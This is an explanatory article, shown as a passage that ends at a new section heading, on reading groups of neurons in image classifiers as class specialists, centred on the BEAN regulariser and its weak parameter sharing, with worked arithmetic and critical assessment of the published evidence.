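# Weak Parameter Sharing and Modularity: Reading Groups of Neurons in a Classifier as Class Specialists

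## What a neuron contributes to a class, and what it means for neurons to share weights

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes one number on. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. A classifier is a network that sorts its inputs into a fixed list of classes, for instance pictures of handwritten digits into 0 to 9.

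A neuron's purpose is rarely obvious from the weights of a trained classifier. One proposal is to read neurons in groups. In some classifiers, neurons in one layer fall into groups whose members have similar weights toward the outputs and fire together, so one can read a whole group as "the neurons that help recognise the digit 4". *BEAN* (Gao, Ascoli and Zhao, 2019), a paper on a training penalty that encourages such groups, described the similarity as "weak parameter sharing". Whether this reading is sound depends first on how a neuron's weights affect the network's answer, and for one layer the arithmetic is simple enough to write out in full.

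### A digit classifier with one hidden layer

The usual test case is MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 pixels by 28, which makes 784 brightness values. One of the networks that Gao and colleagues trained on it has a single hidden layer (a layer between the pixels and the outputs) of 500 neurons. Such a network works in three steps:

- Each hidden neuron $i$ computes its activation, $h_i = \max(0,\; b_i + \sum_p v_{pi}x_p)$. Here $x_p$ is the brightness of pixel $p$, $v_{pi}$ is the weight from that pixel, and $b_i$ is a constant, the bias. Taking the maximum with zero is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit. A neuron fires when its activation is above zero.
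- Each class $c$ receives a score, its logit: $z_c = \beta_c + \sum_i h_i w_{ic}$. The ten numbers $w_{i0}, \dots, w_{i9}$ are the outgoing weights of neuron $i$, one per digit, and $\beta_c$ is the bias of the class.
- The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$.

The logit for class $c$ is the sum of a bias and one term, $h_i w_{ic}$, for each neuron. A neuron with activation 2.0 and a weight of 1.5 toward digit 4 adds exactly 3.0 to the logit for 4, regardless of the other 499 neurons' activations. Since a ReLU activation is never negative, the sign of the weight determines whether the neuron can only raise that logit or only lower it. Switching off a group $G$ of neurons on an image changes the logit for class $c$ by exactly $-\sum_{i \in G} h_i w_{ic}$, so one can calculate the effect before running the experiment.

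This exactness holds only for the last hidden layer. In earlier layers, a neuron's output passes through another ReLU before it reaches the logits, so its contribution depends on other neurons. Suppose a neuron in the second of two hidden layers has a bias of −3 and receives 2 from neuron A and 2 from neuron B. Its activation is 1. Removing either A or B brings the sum to −1 and the activation to 0. If B is already gone, removing A changes nothing, so there is no fact about how much of the activation came from A. A claim that an early neuron adds a certain amount to the score for the digit 4 therefore applies only to a particular image and a particular state of the other neurons.

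The additive split also doesn't apply to the probabilities. Adding 1 to a class's logit raises its probability from 50% to about 73%, but from 99% to only about 99.6%.

### Centring the weights

Only the differences between a neuron's outgoing weights affect the network's probabilities. Adding a constant $a$ to all ten outgoing weights of neuron $i$ changes every logit by the same amount, $h_i a$. The factor $e^{h_i a}$ then appears in the numerator of the softmax and in every term of its denominator, so it cancels, and the probabilities stay the same for every image. A large positive weight toward digit 4 therefore can't be interpreted without comparing it to the weights toward the other digits.

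The remedy is to subtract from each weight the neuron's average over the classes:

$$\tilde w_{ic} = w_{ic} - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} w_{ik}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. Take a small classifier for the digits 4, 7 and 9 only, and a neuron with weights 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5 toward them. In raw form the neuron seems to support all three digits, and 4 most. The average is 1.0, so the centred weights are +1.0, −0.5 and −0.5: evidence for a 4 and against a 7 or a 9. If the neuron fires at 2.0 and the logits were level before, both versions of the weights give the digit 4 a probability of about 91%. The correction can even reverse a reading. Weights of 3.0, 3.5 and 3.5 look like strong support for the digit 4, but centred they are about −0.33, +0.17 and +0.17, and the neuron counts against it.

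The part that centring removes is mostly an accident. Under the usual training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, the gradient for the weight $w_{ic}$ on one image is $h_i(p_c - y_c)$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Summed over the classes this is zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never moves a neuron's average outgoing weight, which stays wherever the random starting values happened to put it. (Optimisers that scale each weight's step separately, such as the Adam method that Gao and colleagues used, can shift it, though the shift still cancels in the softmax.)

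The scale of a neuron's weights is also partly arbitrary. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so two neurons can do the same job with outgoing weight vectors of different lengths. To judge whether two neurons have similar weights, it makes more sense to compare the patterns of their centred weights, or their contributions $h_i \tilde w_{ic}$, than the raw weights.

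### Hard, soft and weak sharing

In most of deep learning, sharing weights means hard sharing, which is stricter than having similar weights because the network stores one number and uses it in several places. The standard example is the convolutional network, which slides the same small filter over every position of an image. If a nine-by-nine image is divided into nine patches of three by three pixels, a separate filter for each patch takes 81 weights in total, while a shared filter takes nine. Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in the Machine*, give two purposes for hard sharing. It reduces the number of weights to store and train, and it applies the same operation everywhere, so the network processes a stroke the same way wherever it appears.

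Soft sharing replaces the identity with a pull. Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced it in 1992 with a penalty that makes weights cheap when they lie close to one of a few common values:

$$-\sum_j \log \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(w_j \mid \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

The sum over $j$ runs over the network's weights, and each $k$ labels a bell curve with centre $\mu_k$, width $\sigma_k$ and share $\pi_k$. Training adjusts the curves along with the weights, so nobody has to choose the common values or assign weights to them beforehand. In Bayesian terms, the mixture of curves is a prior over weights. The weights form clusters of nearly equal values, though no two have to be exactly equal. The method groups individual weights from anywhere in the network, rather than making two neurons alike in all ten of their outgoing weights.

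The word "soft" has since also been used for sharing in which each layer's weights are a mixture of a few common templates, $W^{(i)} = \sum_j \alpha^{(i)}_j T^{(j)}$, with learned coefficients $\alpha^{(i)}_j$. Savarese and Maire (2019) build networks this way in *Learning Implicitly Recurrent CNNs Through Parameter Sharing*. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their 28-layer network with one template per group of layers had 12 million parameters and an error of 4.01%, compared with 36 million and 4.0% without sharing. Two layers often ended up with nearly the same coefficients without being constrained to, and one could then replace them with a single layer that runs twice, turning soft sharing into hard sharing. Savarese and Maire found no such similarity between the parameters of different layers in ordinary convolutional networks, so training does not produce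 it by default.

Weights are weakly shared when they become similar during training, even though each is stored separately. Ott and colleagues demonstrated this by untying the filters in convolutional networks, giving each image position its own weights, and training the networks on MNIST images shifted horizontally and vertically by random amounts. The filters at different positions became more similar during training, and larger shifts increased this similarity. Without shifts, the filters became less similar. Rotating the images did not make them more similar, and adding noise did so only at very high levels, and less than shifting did. With shifts of up to 10%, the untied network was nearly as accurate as the convolutional one on unshifted validation images, reaching 99.19% compared with 99.31%. The filters become similar because shifting exposes every position to the same strokes over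 time, so their weights receive similar updates.

The same reasoning is exact for two neurons in the last hidden layer. The gradient $h_i(p_c - y_c)$ depends on the neuron only through its activation. If two neurons have equal activations on every image throughout training, plain gradient descent changes their outgoing weights by identical amounts at every step, so any difference between those weights comes from their random initialisation. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that difference toward zero, so the two neurons should end up with similar outgoing weights. This case is idealised, since real neurons have only roughly similar activations, and the argument does not explain why their activations would become similar.

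Gao and colleagues' networks fall between soft and weak sharing and don't fit neatly into either, because a penalty encourages the groups but nothing forces two neurons to take the same value. The label "weak" describes how closely the weights match, regardless of what made them match.

So far, sharing has meant that different neurons have the same or similar weights. People also use the term when different classes use the same weights, as when one detector for a vertical stroke serves both the 4 and the 9. *Modularity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Sun and Guyon (2023), describes methods that look for parameters responsible for only one class, and others that split a network into a tree so that its later layers do not share features across different sets of classes. Extensive weak sharing within a group makes the group easier to read as a unit, but if classes also share many weights, it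 is harder to match the group to a single digit.

### Assemblies and modules

An assembly is a group of neurons in one layer that have similar outgoing weights and are active on the same inputs. "The same inputs" can mean the same images or only the same class of images, and this choice can change conclusions about groups. For example, two neurons may have nearly the same outgoing weights in favour of the digit 4, while one fires on upright 4s and the other on slanted ones. They have similar effects on the logits but never on the same image, so they count as one assembly only if "the same inputs" means the same class.

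The term comes from neuroscience. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one brain cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. Cells that are often active together would bind into a "cell assembly", which could act as a unit and represent something perceived or thought of. The slogan "cells that fire together wire together" is a later summary of this idea. The analogy is loose in a classifier of the kind above, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, because neurons in the same layer have no connections to one another. The pattern of connections to the next layer can resemble Hebb's wiring, so two neurons count as linked if both connect strongly to the same unit above them. The learning rule also differs, since Hebb's connections strengthen through joint activity alone, whereas a classifier's weights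 change in response to errors.

A module is any part of a network that one can study largely apart from the rest, and an assembly is one kind of module. Sun and Guyon report that there is no universally agreed definition of modularity and that different fields attach different properties to it, including the autonomy of the parts, their specialisation, and whether one can reuse or replace them. Modules may also overlap or divide a network cleanly. Two of these properties are easily confused. Structural modularity means that connections are strong within groups of neurons and weak between them. In a layered network, connections within a group have to run between layers or through common targets. Functional specialisation means that a group matters for one class or task and little for the others. A group could be nearly cut off from the rest of the network and still contribute a little to recognising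 every digit, while the neurons that matter for the digit 4 might be scattered through the network without forming a structurally separate group.

### Why read groups at all

The simplest approach would be to interpret neurons one at a time. The traditional obstacle is the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that features overlap when a network has more of them to represent than it has neurons.

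A group of neurons can be easier to interpret than its members. If neuron A fires at 1.0 on 4s and 7s, and neuron B fires at 1.0 on 4s and 9s, neither responds only to 4s, but their sum is 2.0 on 4s and 1.0 on 7s and 9s. Summing helps only to the extent that the members' responses to other digits differ. If both neurons fired at 1.0 on 4s and 7s, their sum would be 2.0 on both digits and would not distinguish them. The more strictly a grouping method requires members to fire on the same inputs, the more likely this becomes. Members can also be redundant. If fifty neurons each add 0.2 to a logit, their total of 10 may decide the answer, but removing any one of them would barely change that total.

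The case against single neurons has weakened recently, at least for large models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judged neurons in language models by what they add to the output, whereas much earlier work looked at what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic by its inputs, since it fires for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the word "John" to the output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise report that neurons can be described briefly and fire predictably. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,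 found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to separate overlapping features. Cammarata goes further and disputes that superposition explains the classic examples, though he presents this as a working hypothesis.

Groups of neurons are still worth studying. Shone and Dunlap also found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, and that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. So a model can rely on a set of neurons even when each one is interpretable on its own. Their method also gives a good reason to start from outgoing weights, as the logit decomposition does.

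### What would count as evidence

A group's weights show how it would affect the logits if it fired, but finding out when it fires requires recordings of its activity. Recordings alone are not enough either, because a group may fire on every 4 and have centred weights so close to zero that it has practically no effect on the classification. In the last hidden layer, weights and activity together completely determine the group's direct contribution.

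Ablation means switching off neurons or weights and measuring what the network can no longer do. In the last hidden layer, the change in the logits can be calculated directly, so ablation only adds whether that change is large enough to alter the network's answers. Ablation is much more informative in earlier layers, where the decomposition fails, but its results there can be ambiguous. Performance may hold up because the group is idle or because other neurons compensate for it, and a drop may partly result from the removal putting later layers in an unusual state.

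Researchers can train or build networks with class-specific groups to show that such groups are possible and measure how much they reduce accuracy, but these networks are poor evidence about networks trained in the ordinary way. Theory can predict when specialisation should arise, provided it assumes conditions that resemble real training. Results on larger models help show whether findings from classifying ten digits apply to models with thousands of classes or no classes.

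Each of these measurements needs a null comparison, in which the same measurement is made on random groups or shuffled weights to show what chance alone would give. The centred outgoing weights of 500 neurons are 500 points in a nine-dimensional space, so some of them will be close neighbours whatever the network has learned. A clustering algorithm set to find ten groups will return ten groups even from random weights. Every neuron that fires at all has some digit on which it fires most, and if those digits were assigned at random, 500 neurons would still form ten "specialist" groups of about fifty each.

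## A training penalty that groups neurons by digit

If two neurons in the last hidden layer fire alike throughout training, their outgoing weights receive the same updates and end up similar. Ordinary training has no obvious mechanism that makes neurons fire alike in the first place. Gao and colleagues add one with BEAN ("biologically-enhanced artificial neuronal assembly") regularisation, an extra term in the training loss that is large when two neurons connect strongly to the same outputs but fire differently. Among networks that classify equally well, the loss is therefore lower for those in which neurons that wire together also fire together. This reverses Hebb's slogan that neurons that fire together wire together.

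### How the penalty works

The penalty links two neurons through the units of the next layer that both connect to, much as network scientists link two people who have a friend in common. Each outgoing weight first becomes a connection strength:

$$f(w) = |\tanh(\gamma w)|$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Its absolute value gives a weight of zero a strength of 0 and a large weight of either sign a strength close to 1. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly the curve flattens. Gao and colleagues set it to 1 in all their experiments, so weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 have strengths of about 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96.

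The first-order correlation between neurons $i$ and $j$ multiplies their strengths toward each unit of the next layer and takes the average:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} f(w_{ic})\,f(w_{jc})$$

In the last hidden layer, $C$ is the number of classes. The penalty then multiplies this correlation by the squared difference between the two neurons' activations, and averages over all inputs and all pairs:

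$$L_{\text{BEAN}} = \frac{1}{S N^2}\sum_{s}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij}\,(h_{si} - h_{sj})^2$$

Here $S$ is the number of inputs, $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer, and $h_{si}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $s$. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus $\alpha L_{\text{BEAN}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Gao and colleagues call this variant BEAN-1.

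The example is again a classifier for the digits 4, 7 and 9 only, with each neuron's outgoing weights listed in that order. Neurons with weights (2, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0, 0) both support the 4. Their strengths toward it are 0.964 and 0.905, so $A$ is 0.964 × 0.905 / 3, or about 0.29. If the first neuron fires at 1.0 on some image and the second at 0.2, the squared difference is 0.64 and the pair adds about 0.19 to the sum. If the second fires at 0.9 instead, the pair adds about 0.003. A neuron with weights (0, 0, 2) shares no output with either of them, so its correlation with both is zero and differences in firing add nothing to the penalty.

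Training can lower the penalty on a pair of neurons by making their activations more alike or by weakening their connections to shared outputs. Strengthening a connection never lowers the penalty, so the penalty does not directly push the neurons' outgoing weights to be similar. Weak sharing arises indirectly, because the penalty makes the activations more alike and the classification loss then gives the neurons similar updates.

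BEAN's penalty pulls on the weights much as an ℓ1 penalty does, which penalizes the absolute size of every weight and drives many of them to zero. Near zero, $|\tanh(w)|$ is almost the same as $|w|$. But the strength of BEAN's penalty varies from connection to connection. The penalty for connecting a neuron to the digit 4 is small if the neurons already connected to the 4 fire as it does, and large if they don't.

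This penalizes neurons that are shared between classes. Suppose a neuron detects a vertical stroke that occurs in both 4s and 9s, and has weights (2, 0, 2). Its correlation is about 0.31 with a neuron that supports only the 4, and the same with one that supports only the 9. It fires on images of both digits, whereas the neuron for 4 does not fire on a 9 and the neuron for 9 does not fire on a 4. Such a neuron might be useful in an ordinary network, but BEAN pushes training to replace it with neurons that serve one digit each.

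The penalty in the last hidden layer is exactly zero when the neurons form ten groups, each group connects to only one digit, and all its members fire identically. This arrangement loses no accuracy if the layers below can compute a good detector for each digit. The groups that Gao and colleagues looked for are close to this arrangement, but it isn't the only solution. Nine groups would also work, because the tenth digit can have a bias high enough to win whenever no group fires.

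### What the connection measure misses

The connection strength drops the sign of a weight, so the penalty doesn't distinguish neurons that support a digit from neurons that oppose it. Take two neurons with weights (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1). The first pushes the logits toward 7 and away from 9, and the second does the reverse. Each has a strength of 0.762 toward both digits, so $A$ is 2 × 0.762² / 3, or about 0.39, which is higher than the 0.29 of the two neurons that agree about the 4. The penalty therefore pulls the opposed pair toward firing at the same level on the same images, where their contributions would cancel exactly. The classification loss works against this, and training may weaken their connections instead. In the 2021 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues justify the absolute value by analogy with brain studies, which record only whether a connection exists. They suggest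 separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons as a future extension.

The correlation $A$ is better described as a measure of strong shared targets than of similar weights. Two neurons with identical weights of (0.1, 0, 0) have an $A$ of only about 0.003, while neurons with weights of (2, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2) have an $A$ of 0.31. The neuron with weights (2, 2, 2) has no effect on the probabilities, since centring its weights leaves three zeros.

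A second variant, BEAN-2, uses what Gao and colleagues call the second-order correlation. The idea is that one shared output may be too weak a sign that two neurons belong to the same group. Two neurons that both connect to the same two outputs form a closed loop of four connections, and network scientists count such loops to measure how strongly a two-layer graph clusters. Gao and colleagues also relate the measure to a hypothesis about the brain, under which neurons with many shared partners are more likely to lie close enough to form a synapse. The formula is

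$$A^{(2)}_{ij} = \frac{1}{C^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{k} f(w_{ic})\,f(w_{jc})\,f(w_{ik})\,f(w_{jk})$$

According to Gao and colleagues, this requires at least two shared outputs with strong connections. A little algebra contradicts them. The double sum factors into two identical sums, one over $c$ and one over $k$, each equal to $C A_{ij}$. So

$$A^{(2)}_{ij} = \left(\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} f(w_{ic})\,f(w_{jc})\right)^{2} = A_{ij}^2$$

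and the second-order correlation is simply the square of the first. One shared output is enough. The neurons (2, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0, 0) share only the digit 4, and their second-order correlation is about 0.085. The mismatch arises because the double sum includes the terms where $c$ and $k$ are the same output, which do not form a loop. Leaving those terms out would give this pair a correlation of zero. It would also exempt every pair of neurons with a single digit in common, so two neurons for the 4 would no longer have any reason to fire alike.

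Squaring still changes the relative size of the penalties. In a ten-class network, two neurons with full-strength connections to one common output have an $A$ of 0.1, and with three common outputs 0.3. The squares are 0.01 and 0.09, so BEAN-2 penalises sharing three outputs nine times as heavily as sharing one, compared with three times under BEAN-1. BEAN-2 should therefore leave each neuron connected to fewer outputs. It also needs a larger $\alpha$ because the squares are small. In a test with ten training images per digit, the best $\alpha$ was 1 for BEAN-1 and 100, the largest value tried, for BEAN-2.

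The formulas also allow the BEAN-1 penalty to be lowered without changing the logits. Suppose one divides the incoming weights and biases of a ReLU layer by a constant $c$ above 1 and multiplies the outgoing weights by $c$. The activations shrink by a factor of $c$, and their squared differences by $c^2$. The connection strengths grow by less than a factor of $c$, because tanh flattens out, so $A$ grows by less than $c^2$ and the penalty always falls. With $c$ = 10, the outgoing weights (2, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0, 0) of two neurons become (20, 0, 0) and (15, 0, 0). Their correlation rises only from 0.29 to 0.33, while the squared difference shrinks a hundredfold, so the pair's contribution to the penalty drops by about 99%.

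BEAN-2 behaves the same way when the weights are large. When they are small, $A^2$ can grow by a factor of nearly $c^4$, which raises the penalty, but rescaling in the opposite direction then lowers it. Either way, rescaling can reduce the penalty without changing which neurons work together. Weight decay would limit this because it penalises large weights, but Gao and colleagues compared regularisers one at a time. Evidence of groups therefore has to come from the trained weights, the activity and the effects of removing neurons, not from a low penalty.

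### The groups in the trained networks

Gao and colleagues trained the network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons on MNIST, along with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from 1998. On CIFAR-10 they trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network. They applied BEAN to the dense layers, in which every neuron connects to every unit of the next layer. They then ran k-means clustering on the neurons' outgoing weights in the last dense layer. K-means divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies as close as possible to the centre of its cluster.

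To judge the clusters they used the silhouette score. For neuron $i$ it is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b_i$ is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A score close to 1 means that the neuron sits firmly in its cluster. Zero puts it on the border between two, and a negative score suggests that it belongs elsewhere. The networks trained with BEAN scored about 0.9 on average, and ten clusters gave the best fit on both datasets. The same networks without the penalty scored about 0.5, which Gao and colleagues took to mean no clear clustering.

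A score of 0.9 means that neurons are ten times as far from the nearest other cluster as from the other neurons in their own. If each group has a typical weight $m$ toward its own digit and weights near zero elsewhere, the centres of two groups are $\sqrt{2}\,m$ apart. Neurons in the same group would then differ by roughly 14% of $m$ on average, which is very close for weights that the network stores separately.

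The number ten is less informative because each neuron in the last hidden layer has one outgoing weight per class. The space of weights therefore has ten axes, and a penalty that removes most connections will move neurons onto them. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty could do this without comparing any activations. The natural control would be an ℓ1 network with equally many zero weights, but Gao and colleagues compared silhouette scores only with those of networks that had no such penalty.

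Neurons that have lost all their outgoing weights could also inflate the score. They all sit at the same point, so they form a perfectly tight cluster even though they do nothing. Gao and colleagues report that BEAN disconnects a substantial share of neurons, and they don't mention removing them first when they describe the clustering. This may not have mattered much in these networks, since ten digit groups plus a cluster of dead neurons would make eleven clusters, and ten fitted best.

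The score of 0.5 for ordinary networks is also hard to judge without a null comparison. Random points in ten dimensions tend to lie at similar distances from one another, so k-means clusters of such points usually score well below 0.5. Clustering shuffled copies of the same weights would have shown whether ordinary training already produces some grouping, which BEAN would then be strengthening.

Gao and colleagues plotted the clusters with t-SNE, a method that places points in a picture so that near neighbours in the original space stay close together. It does not preserve the distances between clusters or their sizes, and with some settings it can split evenly spread points into clumps. The plots show clearly separated groups of neurons, but t-SNE could produce similar gaps from much weaker clusters. The silhouette score is better evidence, as long as it is computed from the weights and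 not from the t-SNE positions.

The neurons' activity fits the clusters. In a LeNet-5 trained with BEAN-2, Gao and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the images of each digit. For every digit, only the neurons in the group associated with it had high activation. When each neuron is coloured by the class on which it fires most, which is also the class that the class selectivity index uses, the colours largely match the clusters, both for the digits and for the photographs in CIFAR-10. Averages don't show whether the neurons in a group fire on the same images of a 4 or on different ones. The penalty compares activations image by image, so it should favour neurons that fire on the same images.

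Gao and colleagues then ran ten tests on LeNet-5, one for each digit, in which they removed groups of neurons and measured the accuracy on each digit. Without BEAN, there was no clear relation between the digit most associated with a group and the digits on which accuracy fell. This was consistent with what Ari Morcos and colleagues had reported for single neurons in 2018. The relation was clear with BEAN and clearest with BEAN-2.

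For this test, Gao and colleagues grouped neurons by favourite digit rather than by k-means cluster. The experiment therefore shows that neurons which fire most for a digit matter for that digit. Whether the result applies to groups of neurons with similar weights depends on how well the two groupings agree, and the evidence for that is the matching colours in the pictures. They do not describe removing random groups of equal size, although the ten groups partly serve as controls for one another, since removing the neurons for one digit should leave recognition of the other nine intact.

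Given how the logits are computed, this outcome is expected for a group that supplies most of the evidence for one digit and little for the others. The ablation also shows that the drop in the logit is large enough to change the classifier's answers.

### Accuracy with few weights and few images

Gao and colleagues tested whether forcing neurons into groups makes a network less accurate. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 500 neurons on MNIST, from 20 random initialisations. They report that BEAN reduced many of the roughly 897,000 weights to zero without making the network less accurate.

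The comparison also included the ℓ1 penalty and two penalties that remove weights in groups. BEAN-2 needed the fewest weights and arithmetic operations on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. On MNIST it used 69% to 84% fewer operations than the baselines. BEAN-1 kept more weights than BEAN-2 and was the most accurate method. Gao and colleagues attribute the savings in operations to the removal of whole neurons, which happens when all of a neuron's incoming weights or all of its outgoing weights reach zero.

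The clearest gains in accuracy came when training data were scarce. Gao and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on between one and twenty images per digit, repeated each test with 20 random samples of images, and reported these average accuracies on MNIST, in per cent:

| Method | 1 image per digit | 5 images | 10 images | 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 38.63 | 70.21 | 78.97 | 86.68 |
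| Dropout | 40.13 | 72.45 | 82.04 | 89.22 |
| Weight decay | 39.51 | 71.76 | 82.87 | 90.15 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 40.96 | 74.35 | 81.17 | 90.68 |
| Imitation networks | 44.10 | 70.40 | 80.00 | 86.70 |
| BEAN-1 | 54.79 | 83.42 | 87.51 | 92.79 |
| BEAN-2 | 53.75 | 80.76 | 88.08 | 92.97 |

Dropout switches off random neurons during training. Akisato Kimura and colleagues designed imitation networks for this task in 2018. With ten images per digit, BEAN-2 raised accuracy from 78.97% to 88.08%. Weight decay alone reached 82.87%, so a little over five points of that gain are specific to BEAN. With twenty images, BEAN-2's lead over the best alternative shrank to 2.3 points. On Fashion-MNIST with ten images, BEAN-2 reached 70.21%, against 68.00% for imitation networks.

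These results relied on more labelled data than the column headings show. Gao and colleagues chose the strength of each regulariser on a validation set of 10,000 labelled images, compared with the 100 used for training in the ten-image test. The comparison between methods is still fair because all of them had the same help. But someone with only 100 labelled digits could not choose $\alpha$ this way, and BEAN-1's accuracy fell when $\alpha$ was much too small or much too large.

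Gao and colleagues attribute the improvement to sparse connections and weak sharing within groups. Sparsity alone seems unlikely to explain it, because the ℓ1 penalty did much worse, though nobody matched the two methods for the number of weights removed. A simple explanation could be the co-activation part of the penalty. If all the neurons in a group fire alike, a layer with many neurons behaves like a layer with about ten, and a network with fewer independent parts is less able to memorise 100 images. Similar firing would then produce both the weak sharing and the better accuracy, and the similar weights need not cause the improvement.

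The 2021 version added a third variant, BEAN-cos, which measures the similarity of two neurons by the cosine of the angle between their outgoing weight vectors. Cosine similarity keeps the signs of the weights, so it is −1 for the opposed neurons (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1). BEAN-cos beat the older regularisers, but did worse than BEAN-1 with one or five images and worse than BEAN-2 with ten or twenty. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the cosine having no second-order version. That can't be the whole reason, since their second-order correlation is only a square, and one can square a cosine just as easily.

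### The groups for 4 and for 9 and 7

Gao and colleagues based their reading of whole groups as class specialists on one of these small-data networks, a LeNet-5 they had trained with BEAN-2 on ten images per digit. They plotted the outgoing weights in its last dense layer and coloured the neurons by assembly. All the neurons in one assembly had high positive weights toward the digit 4, so they concluded that this assembly helps the model identify that digit. They read another assembly as distinguishing between 9 and 7.

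Neurons with positive weights toward 4 can only raise the logit for 4, which supports part of the first reading. But the group helps recognise 4s only if its weights toward the other digits are lower and it fires mainly on 4s. The lower weights are likely because this network's weights are sparse. The best evidence that the group fires mainly on 4s is the activity averages, but these come from the experiments on ordinary MNIST training, where the network was trained on far more than 100 images.

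The interpretation of the second group leaves more unresolved because it depends on the signs of the weights. Weights of +1 toward 9 and −1 toward 7 would fit it. If such a group has a total activation of 1.5, it raises the logit for 9 by 1.5 and lowers the logit for 7 by 1.5, which multiplies the odds of 9 against 7 by $e^3$, or about 20. But the group can only move the odds toward 9, so the network needs other neurons or a suitable bias to recognise a 7. "Evidence for 9 and against 7" would describe such a group more accurately than a phrase that suggests it decides between the two.

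If the group instead had equal positive weights toward both digits, it would separate 7s and 9s from all other digits but would not help tell 7s from 9s. The penalty treats these cases alike, because two neurons with weights (0, 1, 1) have the same correlation of 0.39 as two neurons with weights (0, −1, 1). The assembly may also contain some neurons that support 9 and others that support 7. K-means would separate these because it works on signed weights, but the second-order correlation would group them together. Gao and colleagues used that correlation to order the neurons in an accompanying heat map, but they do not state which method assigned the colours.

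Both readings are based on a figure of one network, the only one of 20 in this setting whose groups Gao and colleagues interpret. They trained each network on a different sample of images and do not report how often a group for 4, or a group for 9 and 7, appears in the other 19. The 20 networks misclassified about 12% of test images on average, so an account of the groups would also have to explain those errors.

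It would be easy to test this directly by removing the group for 9 and 7, which should turn some 9s into 7s without affecting the 4s. The published ablations show how accuracy on each digit changed, but not which wrong digits the network predicted. They also used neurons grouped by favourite digit, in a network trained on more data.

Even if the readings hold, they apply only to the last hidden layer. Neurons there connect directly to the outputs, each of which stands for a digit, so a neuron's strongest connection suggests a label for it. Neurons in a lower layer connect to hundreds of unlabelled neurons instead, and nothing in the penalty favours ten groups or matches groups with classes. Gao and colleagues write that the effect of BEAN on lower layers is not yet clear.

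### A related penalty, and the lack of replications

A separate line of work suggests that similar firing is enough to produce digit groups, even without any reference to outgoing weights. Tong, van Dijk and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Neuron Structuring with Graph Spectral Regularization*, arranged 64 neurons of a hidden layer in an eight-by-eight grid and penalised differences in activation between linked neurons. The penalty has nearly the same form as BEAN's, with a fixed grid in place of the correlation $A$:

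$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,(z_i - z_j)^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between neurons $i$ and $j$ on the grid. In a classifier trained on MNIST, images of the same digit came to activate the same region of the grid. These regions helped explain mistakes. When the network misread a 9 as a 7, the image had strongly activated the region for 7, and the digit also looked much like a 7 to a human. The penalty reduced accuracy about as much as ordinary ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties on the activations.

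The grid layer came before three convolutional layers, so these groups formed further from the outputs than the assemblies of Gao and colleagues, and one cannot read their effect on the logits directly from their weights. The digit 4 had no region of its own, and Tong and colleagues describe it as the null case. The network may have treated 4 as the digit that remains when no other region is active, much as a classifier with nine groups could handle the tenth digit through its bias. A class can therefore lack a group of specialists even when training encourages groups.

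No other research group appears to have published a replication of BEAN. The journal's page for the article by Gao and colleagues listed 13 citations in February 2026. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience*, the editors of the collection in which the article appeared (Krichmar, Olds and colleagues, 2021) describe the assemblies as interpretable and the performance as state of the art, but they summarise the results without testing them. Gao's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable and Interactive Representation Learning on Geometric Data* (2022), includes a chapter on BEAN with the same experiments. Almost all the evidence for the method and for the interpretations of its groups therefore still comes from its designers, who tested it on small images in ten classes.

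## Evidence from clustering the weights of ordinary networks

BEAN's penalty encourages the groups of neurons that Gao and colleagues later found. Reading groups as class specialists in ordinary classifiers requires groups that form without such a penalty. The networks Gao and colleagues trained without BEAN only weakly suggest such groups, with a silhouette score of about 0.5. Between 2017 and 2022, other researchers searched trained networks for groups more directly, mostly with methods from network science and often using only the weights.

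### Communities of neurons with similar connections

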